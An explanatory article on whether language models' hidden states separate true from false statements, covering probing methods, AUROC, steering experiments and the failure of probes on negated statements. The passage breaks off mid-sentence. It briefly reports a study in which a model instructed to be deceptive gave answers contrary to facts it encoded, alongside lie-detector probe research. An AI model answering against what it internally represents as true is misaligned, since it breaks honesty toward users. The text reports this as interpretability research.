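# How well language models separate true from false in affirmative, negated, "and" and "or" statements

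## What does it mean for a model to separate true from false statements?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. While it processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers, which researchers can record. Since 2022, researchers have studied whether these numbers differ systematically between true and false sentences. For short factual claims such as "The city of Paris is in France", they do, and a simple formula can often use them to sort true from false almost without error. The sorting is less reliable when a sentence contains "not" or joins two claims with "and" or "or", and it has been least reliable with "or".

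Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that is false or unsupported, and reading a model's internal numbers might catch some of these errors. Most experiments so far use models released in 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 70 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. Few of these measurements exist for the strongest systems of late 2026, which are far more capable.

### From a sentence to a hidden state

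The models in these experiments are transformers, which process text in layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. Each layer then updates every token's vector by adding the outputs of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks up to that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model used throughout this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore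 produces 320 hidden states, and researchers have to choose which of them to examine for information about whether the sentence is true.

Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a token cannot draw on the tokens after it. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the hidden state at "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name France or Spain, so it cannot encode whether the whole sentence is true. The hidden state at the full stop can, because it can draw on every token in the sentence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore read the hidden state at the final token in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, as do most other researchers.

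In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether information about a statement actually reaches its full stop by transplanting hidden states from one run of a model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two city statements already marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one placing Chicago in Canada. They then ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the hidden states. In the Chicago run, they replaced one hidden state at a time with its Toronto counterpart and measured how far the model's prediction moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing the state at the city's name had an effect, as one would expect, and so did replacing the states at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Replacing the state at the statement's final word or its full stop, which lie in between, also had a strong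 effect.

The full stop is the better of those two places. At the final word, Marks and Tegmark sometimes saw states cluster by the word itself, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. LLaMA-2-70B was a partial exception, gathering information at the full stop for statements about cities but not about Spanish vocabulary. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, where information from a sentence seems to move to its full stop within the early layers.

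### Four logical forms

A clause, in what follows, is a single claim with no "and" or "or" in it. Experimenters build statements of four logical forms out of clauses:

- Affirmative: "The city of Paris is in France." (true)
- Negated: "The city of Paris is not in France." (false)
- Conjunction: "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Lyon is in Spain." (false)
- Disjunction: "It is the case either that Paris is in France or that Lyon is in Spain." (true)

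Whether a statement is affirmative or negated is its polarity. The truth of the other forms follows from the truth of the clauses A and B:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

The "or" in this table is inclusive, so a disjunction with two true clauses is true. In everyday English, "either … or" often suggests that only one clause is true. A conjunction is true in one of the table's four rows and a disjunction in three, so dataset builders adjust how often the clauses are true until half the compound statements are true.

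### Reading truth with a linear probe

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If true statements lie mostly on one side of some flat boundary in that space and false statements mostly on the other, then a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to tell them apart. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes such a sum. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

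p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. The weights w also define a direction in the space, called the truth direction. Moving a hidden state along this direction raises its score.

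There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression starts from labelled statements and adjusts the weights step by step until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The mass-mean probe needs no adjusting at all. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements and subtracts the average hidden state of the false ones:

w = (mean of true states) − (mean of false states).

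The mass-mean probe and logistic regression can give different directions, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that only two of a state's numbers matter. The first averages 2 points higher in true statements than in false ones, and the second has the same average in both groups. Within each group, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and tend to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.8), perhaps because both depend on the topic. The mass-mean probe uses only the first number. Logistic regression, given enough well-behaved data, subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. This keeps the gap at 2 but cancels much of the shared variation, reducing the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.6. Logistic regression therefore gives the better classifier, even though truth affects only the first number.

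Marks and Tegmark regard this tilt as a fault if the aim is to find how the model represents truth. They use the plain difference of means to test on new kinds of statement, and correct it for shared variation only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training ones. They prove that, for bell-shaped data with equal spread in both groups, the corrected version points the same way as logistic regression. In their larger models, the choice of direction had little effect on classification accuracy, but it could matter a good deal for changing the model's behaviour. When they added a direction learned from city statements to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states to make it treat false Spanish translations as true, the difference of means achieved 77% of the full effect and the logistic regression direction 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%. Sadeghi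 and Becker report that, in newer models, the direction that best detects truthfulness differs from the one that best alters it, which lies closer to the difference of means.

### Measuring how well the groups separate

It is tempting to ask how far apart the average true statement and the average false statement lie, and to stop there. But the same distance can mean clean separation or a muddle, depending on how widely each group spreads. Here are two invented datasets of six statements each, with the score that some probe gives to each statement:

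| Dataset | Scores of false statements | Scores of true statements | Gap between means | AUROC | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Wide | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6, 9 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

False statements have an average score of 4 and true ones an average of 6 in both datasets. A cut-off at 5 sorts every statement correctly in the narrow dataset, but no cut-off does so in the wide one, because a false statement there scores 7 and a true one scores 3.

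AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Each dataset has three true and three false statements, which makes nine pairs. In the narrow dataset, the true statement scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. In the wide dataset, the true statement scoring 3 outscores one false statement, the one scoring 6 outscores two, and the one scoring 9 outscores all three. That makes six pairs out of nine, or an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, so flipping the sign of its weights would make it almost perfect.

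The separation ratio divides the variance between the groups by the variance within them. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The two group means, 4 and 6, each lie 1 away from the overall mean of 5, so the between-group variance is 1 in both datasets. The within-group variance is about 0.17 in the narrow dataset and 6 in the wide one, so the ratios are 6 and about 0.17. The scores in the wide dataset are six times as spread out, so its ratio is 36 times smaller.

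Researchers use the ratio mainly to choose a layer. Bao and colleagues computed it at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found a peak at layer 12, counting from zero. In the older Llama-2-7B, only the Spanish vocabulary statements produced a clear peak. Poulis and colleagues found that different kinds of statement peak at different layers, and argue for probing every layer. The ratio does not show which group scores higher, because it squares the distance between the means. A dataset that separates backwards therefore gets as high a ratio as one that separates correctly. A ratio averaged over all the numbers in a hidden state can also be low even when one direction through them separates the groups perfectly.

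AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, so a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 while classifying every statement as true, if all of its scores lie above the cut-off. Its accuracy on a balanced dataset would then be 50%. Reports also differ in their criteria for success. Bao and colleagues say that a probe generalises if its AUROC exceeds 0.5, and the AUROC for the wide dataset above is well over that threshold.

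The probe, rather than the model, might be separating true statements from false ones. To test this, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its hidden states for statements about animals. On statements held out from training, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the model's real weights, all four probes scored 1.0, so what they detect comes from the model's training.

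### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Claims that a model "can tell" true disjunctions from false ones may rest on any of three measurements.

Researchers can train and test a probe on the same logical form, for instance on two separate sets of disjunctions. If the probe does well, the hidden states contain information about the truth of disjunctions that a weighted sum can extract. The test has to use new statements, because a probe with more numbers in each hidden state than training statements can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Poulis and colleagues, for example, had 1,116 training statements about cities and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

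Another test is transfer, where researchers train the probe on one form and test it on a different one. Success is a stronger result here because it means that one direction works for both forms. Transfer became a central test after *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that two well-known probing methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. The most striking failure was on negation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) later traced this failure to models separating true from false along different directions for affirmative and negated statements.

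The last measurement uses no probe. Researchers show the model a statement, ask for "True" or "False", and count the correct answers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly for 97% of affirmative statements, 94% of negated ones, 93% of conjunctions and 53% of disjunctions. On a balanced dataset, random guessing would score about 50%, but so would answering "True" every time, even if the model's hidden states separated true from false statements well. The 53% score therefore doesn't show whether the hidden states separate true disjunctions from false ones.

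The same model can score well on one of these measurements and badly on another. In layers 4 to 10 of the same Llama model, the affirmative-trained probe that Poulis and colleagues tested was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. Probes trained on negated statements were almost perfect by the early to middle layers, and the model's own answers were 94% correct. The gap was smaller for counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists reached 0.57. For this reason, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting a fixed direction's score alongside that of a newly trained probe, and warns that a below-chance score alone does not show that the truth has disappeared from the hidden states.

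A model can also answer wrongly even when it has the relevant information. When Long and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be deceptive, its answers to affirmative statements matched the facts only 10% of the time. A model without the relevant information would have been right about 50% of the time. A model may also encode the right answer but generate a wrong one without being told to deceive, according to earlier work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues cited in *Not One Belief* (2026).

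A probe trained on the same kind of material it is tested on usually beats a transferred one. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. So when a probe does poorly on the kind of material it was trained on, that doesn't prove that the information is missing either. Training on that material may just have failed to find the right direction.

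Comparing probes with answers is also difficult because asking the question changes the hidden states. Probes usually read a bare statement, whereas an answer requires a prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple factual statements, truth directions learned from bare text were almost at right angles to those learned after "Is the following correct?", and that performance dropped sharply at some layers when they moved a probe from one setting to the other. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe moved from plain text to a chat format still reached AUROCs of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B.

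The labels in these datasets record whether a statement is true, but a hidden state can reflect only the model's judgement of whether it is. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by collecting cases where a model confidently rejected its own correct answer or confidently endorsed its own wrong one. Directions learned only from correctness labels in one subject and tested in another followed the model's judgement rather than the facts in all eight comparisons. Lu chose these cases because judgement and fact conflict in them, and they involve answers that the models wrote themselves. For statements as easy as "The city of Paris is in France", the model's judgement and the facts nearly always agree, so a probe's results will look the same whichever one it tracks.

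## How clearly do simple affirmative statements separate, and is it truth that separates them?

Simple affirmative statements are the easiest case for a probe. A probe trained and tested on a single one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets is right more than 97% of the time, according to *how well do truth probes generalise*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong. But the true version of a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" is also the more likely text and the one that most people would agree with, so a probe could score 97% by detecting truth, likelihood or agreement.

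### Statements with few shortcuts

Marks and Tegmark wanted claims that their models almost certainly knew, so that a failure would tell them how a model represents truth rather than what it is ignorant of. Their main affirmative datasets are these:

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 354 |
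| Larger than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four." (true) | 1,980 |

The city and translation datasets also have negated versions of the same size. For harder tests, Marks and Tegmark adapted three messier collections from other researchers: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 assorted claims written by GPT-3, and 31,960 statements from CounterFact, a set of factual claims such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish". As an example of the messiness, the GPT-3 collection includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled "true".

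A probe can do well on a carelessly built dataset without detecting truth. For example, many large cities are in China. If the false statements used countries picked evenly from a list, most sentences ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could do well just by recognising the word. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true statements. For the translations, Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the list by hand and deleted ambiguous words.

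To check whether any shortcuts remained, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording alone, without a language model. These classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the datasets.

### What the hidden states look like

Marks and Tegmark first examined the hidden states without training a probe. They gave each statement to the model without asking it to judge the statement, and recorded the hidden state at the full stop. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data varies most and uses no labels. They plotted the states along the two strongest directions, then coloured the points by truth. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the true and false statements of each dataset formed visibly separate groups.

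So truth, or something that goes with it, is among the largest differences between these hidden states. This is partly because all the sentences in a dataset share a template and topic, so little else varies. More surprisingly, the strongest direction for cities in the 13-billion-parameter model also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including the messy ones.

The "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons clustered differently at each model size. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, both datasets separated into true and false statements, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent features that merely correlate with truth in one dataset,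 while larger ones also represent something more abstract. One such correlated feature would be "the first number is bigger", which holds for the true "larger than" statements and the false "smaller than" ones.

Transfer tests support this. *How High Is 0.6?* compares published probe results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones was right 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the largest. The wording-only classifier was right 0% of the time, presumably because it had learned which numbers to expect on which side. The probe in the 13-billion-parameter model had therefore learned something nearly as superficial, which testing on "larger than" statements alone would not have revealed.

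Training on both comparisons together removes that shortcut. Probes trained this way reached 97% accuracy on Spanish translations in both of the larger models, compared with 49% from wording alone. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share no subject matter, so this is among the best evidence that the probes detect something general.

### Truth or likely text?

A general signal that separates true from false statements could reflect how likely a sentence is rather than whether it is true. Language models are trained entirely to predict text, so their hidden states are bound to carry information about likelihood. The random-weights control by Bao and colleagues cannot rule out this explanation. It showed that the signal comes from training, but training also teaches a network which text is likely.

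Marks and Tegmark compared the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to each statement with whether the statement is true. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations. On such data, a probe for likely text would look almost exactly like a probe for truth.

Negated statements tend to be more probable when they are false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, because the association between Paris and France persists despite the "not". The correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations.

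| Statement | Truth | As text |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | likely |
| The city of Paris is in Spain. | false | unlikely |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | false | likely |
| The city of Paris is not in Spain. | true | unlikely |

A probe for likely text should rank the last two statements in the wrong order, and a probe for truth should rank them correctly. Marks and Tegmark tested the first prediction by training probes on 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B had generated, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements often generalized well to the negated sets in LLaMA-2-70B, according to the study's results as quoted in a comment under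 the LessWrong post.

Probes trained on affirmative statements do not carry over to negated ones in every model or at every layer. Where such a probe ranks negated statements backwards, it may be tracking how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. But likelihood is a poor explanation for a single direction that ranks all four statements in the table correctly, even if that direction also detects the word "not". No weighted sum of "this text is likely" and "this text contains a negation" gives the right answer in all four rows, because a negation would have to reverse the effect of likelihood, and a weighted sum can only add to it or subtract from it. If a linear probe succeeds on all four, the network must already have combined the two pieces of information.

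The LessWrong post instead trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using different combinations of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers such as common misconceptions. Of the probes that kept more than 80% of the achievable accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, 94.6% picked up something beyond the likelihood of the text. TruthfulQA is an imprecise test of this, though. One commenter pointed out that it includes the question "Are you conscious?" and marks an answer as correct.

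Neither test separates truth from common belief. Nearly everyone believes that Paris is in France, and the same goes for the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Spain". Marks and Tegmark say that their data cannot distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Agreement with what most people would say is therefore still a good explanation for what the best of these probes detect, although the likelihood of a particular string of words is a poor one.

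### Changing the model's answer

A probe might read a signal that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark addressed this possibility by making models treat false Spanish translations as true. They gave the model two translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabeled one. Then they added a truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the unlabeled statement, where the relevant information had been found in the Chicago and Toronto experiment. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe.

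Let D be the model's probability for TRUE minus its probability for FALSE, averaged over a group of statements. The effect of the intervention on false statements is then

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises the false statements to 0.3. The effect is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. At 100%, the model treats false statements as true with as much confidence as it has in real true ones. For the opposite shift, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction from true statements. These are the results for directions found by the difference of means:

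| Direction learned from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 77% | 90% | 58% | 89% |
| Cities and their negations | 85% | 97% | 81% | 95% |
| Larger than | 71% | 79% | 67% | 101% |
| Larger than and smaller than | 26% | 53% | 66% | 103% |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70% | 54% | 68% | 27% |

A direction learned from statements about the locations of cities thus changes the model's answers about Spanish vocabulary. The models use this information, or something close to it, when they answer.

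The direction in the bottom row comes from generated text unrelated to true and false claims, yet it makes the models treat false statements as true nearly as well as the cities direction does in one model, and better in the other. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations, the only statements they intervened on. If so, the false-to-true half of the experiment cannot tell whether truth or probability explains the result, and the same test on negated translations would be more informative. The true-to-false half does distinguish the two explanations, with 27% against 89% in the larger model.

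In the 13-billion-parameter model, training on both number comparisons gives a better classifier of Spanish translations than training on "larger than" alone, but the resulting direction has a much weaker effect, 26% instead of 71%. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this second puzzle.

### How training could produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text without being told which sentences are true, so it is not obvious why they should keep track of truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that tracking truth helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

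They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were marked as certain not to have happened. Two mentions from the same article were both marked this way 0.090% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if such mentions were scattered at random. This is fairly indirect support, because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports two things that did not happen would count towards the clustering.

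Their toy model starts from the assumption that the clustering exists. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer, for instance "capital of France", "Paris", "capital of Japan", "Tokyo". With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict the second answer better if it notices whether the first was correct. With a very large number of possible answers, the saving in bits approaches

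H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit when half of the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the reward for tracking truth is small but not zero when falsehoods are rare.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages contributions from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which divides the resulting vector by its length. Every token has its own slot in the vector as an input and another as a possible prediction. Suppose the model has read "capital of France" followed by "Rome", and suppose for simplicity that every contribution has size 1. The vector at "Rome" builds up as follows:

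1. The token itself supplies two entries of +1, one for "Rome" as an input and one for its position in the sequence.
2. "Capital of France" contributes +1 to the prediction "Paris", which is the memorised fact, and −1 to its own input slot.
3. "Rome" contributes the mirror image: +1 to the input slot of "capital of Italy", the subject it belongs to, and −1 to the prediction "Rome".

The vector now has six entries of size 1, so its length is √6, or about 2.45. If "Paris" replaces "Rome", the contributions from steps 2 and 3 fall in the same slots with opposite signs and cancel. Only the two entries from step 1 remain, so the length is √2, or about 1.41.

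Before normalisation, no linear probe can use this difference, because the position entry is 1 in both cases and the leftover entries sit in different slots for every fact. Dividing by the length turns the position entry into 0.71 after a true statement and 0.41 after a false one, so a single cut-off between those values separates true from false for every fact. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a linear truth direction exists with the normalisation step but not without it. The same cancellation also makes the vector shorter after a true first statement, so dividing by its length leaves larger scores, and the model predicts the second answer, "Tokyo", with more confidence.

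A one-layer model with all its parameters trainable learned in two phases when trained on 512 subjects with 99% true examples. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. When all the training examples were true, the direction never appeared.

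Larger models match parts of this account. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a claim, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Adding a truth direction to the hidden states tended to raise it again. During the training of EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B, memorisation improved first and the separation between true and false contexts grew more slowly, though the two phases overlapped. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The cancellation trick therefore proves that training can produce a truth direction, but it probably doesn't describe how large models do it.

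"Truth" in the toy model means the answer that appears most often with a subject in the training data, so a misconception repeated in most of the training text would count as true. The toy model also has no word for "not". It computes whether an answer matches the expected one, and that comparison alone would label the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Spain" as false.

### Facts the model does not know

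If the separation depends on memorised facts, it should fade where the model has not memorised them. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested this on small models using pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The method subtracts one sentence's hidden state from the other's and finds the dominant direction among these differences. It requires no training and uses labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true".

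In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. It reached 0.795 on CounterFact and 0.656 on TruthfulQA. The model had not learned much of CounterFact. When prompted to complete 200 of the dataset's statements, it produced the right answer for 64 (32%). This is a lower bound on the share it had learned, because it had only eight tokens to answer, and recognising a false statement can be easier than supplying the true one.

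Part of the drop comes from the method. An ordinary logistic probe scored 0.989 on the well-known facts and 0.854 on CounterFact. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single direction scored 0.638 and the logistic probe 0.841. So the hidden states held much more information about truth than the dominant direction captured, and the loss was greatest when one direction was used for very different kinds of claim.

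It is less clear how much of the rest is due to missing knowledge. Among the three general-purpose base models in the Qwen2.5 family, the logistic probe's AUROC on CounterFact rises with the share of facts that the model can complete, from 0.762 at 28% to 0.854 at 32% and 0.882 at 38%. But OLMo-2-1B completed 33% of the facts, and its probe reached only 0.644. The datasets also differ in more than how familiar their facts are, since TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen to mislead. A cleaner test of Vicidomini's explanation would be to split CounterFact into facts that a given model can and cannot complete, and measure separation in each group.

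### One direction or several?

The full probe's better score on mixed material and the results of intervention experiments both suggest that truth does not lie along a single direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions that could each change the answer. Adding such a direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, and removing it had to turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, with little change to the model's replies to unrelated instructions. They call the result a cone, because any mixture of the directions with positive weights should also work.

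With one direction, removing it flipped at least 98.6% of the correct answers in every model. With five directions, removing random mixtures of them still flipped 97% to 100% in the three larger models (7 to 14 billion parameters), but the figure fell to 65% in Qwen2.5-3B and 27% in Gemma-2-2B.

Yu and colleagues compared these directions with the ordinary difference of means in Gemma-2-9B, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The first direction in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the others had cosines of a few billionths. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the search procedure almost certainly forced the other directions to be at right angles, and their tiny cosines are not evidence of how the model arranges its knowledge. The comparison does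 show that directions at right angles to the difference of means could still flip the answers.

These directions may not all represent truth. The search selected for anything that changed "Yes" to "No", so it could also have found directions for agreement, confidence or the answer itself. When Yu and colleagues let the models answer freely after an intervention, the replies were sometimes "Sí" or "Nein", so at least some of the directions affect more than the two English words. Those directions could still represent agreement or confidence. The experiment also did not include negated statements, for which the correct answer would have differed from the one suggested by the familiar association.

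## Why does the word "not" upset the truth direction?

Adding "not" to a simple factual claim reverses its truth but barely changes its wording. A probe that detects truth should therefore rank negated statements correctly even if its training data contained none. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe this way on LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model with 33 billion parameters, and both failed.

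### Two methods that failed on negation

The first method came from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Their probe is a small neural network, so unlike a linear probe, it can learn a curved boundary between true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, nearly all of them affirmative. They then tested it on statements about a topic left out of the training data, and on negated statements about that topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

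In a second round they made the test easier by adding two things to the training data. One was the set of affirmative statements that the test statements negated. The other was a set of negated statements from a different topic: 550 about companies when the test was on scientific facts, and a similar set of facts when it was on companies. These are the accuracies in percent, each for the best of ten probes:

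| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, round 1 | Negated facts, round 2 | Companies | Negated companies, round 1 | Negated companies, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 37 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| 56 | 82 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| 60 | 83 | 41 | 53 | 72 | 56 | 57 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Five of the six results in the first round were worse than that, and the second-round results were only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that goes with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth. One such feature they suggested was "true and contains no negation".

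That explanation does not fit the lowest scores. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. To score 37%, a probe has to label many true negated statements false and many false ones true, so it must be detecting something that "not" reverses.

The second method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), does without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, gave the probe pairs made of a statement and its negation. If q₁ is the probe's output for the statement and q₂ its output for the negation, training minimises

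(1 − q₁ − q₂)² + min(q₁, q₂)².

The first term rewards outputs for a claim and its negation that add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. But a probe can also bring both terms to zero by giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one. Burns and colleagues tried to keep the probe from using grammatical form by rescaling the states of each group separately. This did not work in LLaMA-30B. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% in all training runs.

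Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a better rescaling would not remove the difficulty, because many properties obey the same rule as truth. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1. They criticize the probes but do not conclude that language models have no beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question.

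### Two truth signals in one hidden state

A year later, Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in which the model does represent truth, and the probes fail because a second signal is mixed in with it. In their account, a hidden state is made up as follows:

hidden state = m + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P + other variation.

Here m is the average state of the dataset that the statement belongs to, with affirmative and negated statements in separate datasets. The truth label τ (tau) is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction. Leaving out m and the other variation, the four Paris sentences come out like this:

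| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Hidden state relative to m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| The city of Paris is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The product τ·p is +1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both about Spain. So t_P sorts statements by whether they would be true without the "not", which here means whether Paris is in the country named. The likelihood of the text follows the same pattern, which makes a probe that relies heavily on t_P hard to distinguish from a probe for likelihood.

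The direction that separates true from false in each group follows by subtraction. For affirmative statements, the average true state minus the average false state is

(m + t_G + t_P) − (m − t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P).

For negated statements, whose average m may be different, it is

(m + t_G − t_P) − (m − t_G + t_P) = 2(t_G − t_P).

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P, and one trained on negated statements points along t_G − t_P. When Bürger and colleagues projected hidden states onto the plane containing t_G and t_P, true and false statements separated along a different line in each group, as the formula predicts. They found the same pattern in LLaMA2-13B-chat, Gemma-7B-Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B. The word "universal" in their title refers partly to the result holding across model families.

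The formula also explains why Levinstein and Herrmann's more flexible probe did not help. In a training set of affirmative statements, p is always +1, so τ and τ·p are the same number for every statement. Such data therefore provides no basis for training a probe of any design to follow one signal rather than the other.

Their second round of training would not have changed this much either. The seven affirmative datasets held about 16,000 statements, so the 550 negated ones made up some 3% of the total. For a difference-of-means probe with equally many true and false statements in each group, the direction is

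t_G + (share affirmative − share negated)·t_P,

which here comes to t_G + 0.93·t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe was a neural network, so this is only a rough guide to what it learned. With equal shares, the second term disappears and the probe points along t_G alone.

### When transfer works, fails or reverses

Whether an affirmative-trained probe works on negated statements depends on the relative lengths of t_G and t_P. The probe's score is the dot product of the hidden state with t_G + t_P, so the average true negated statement outscores the average false one by

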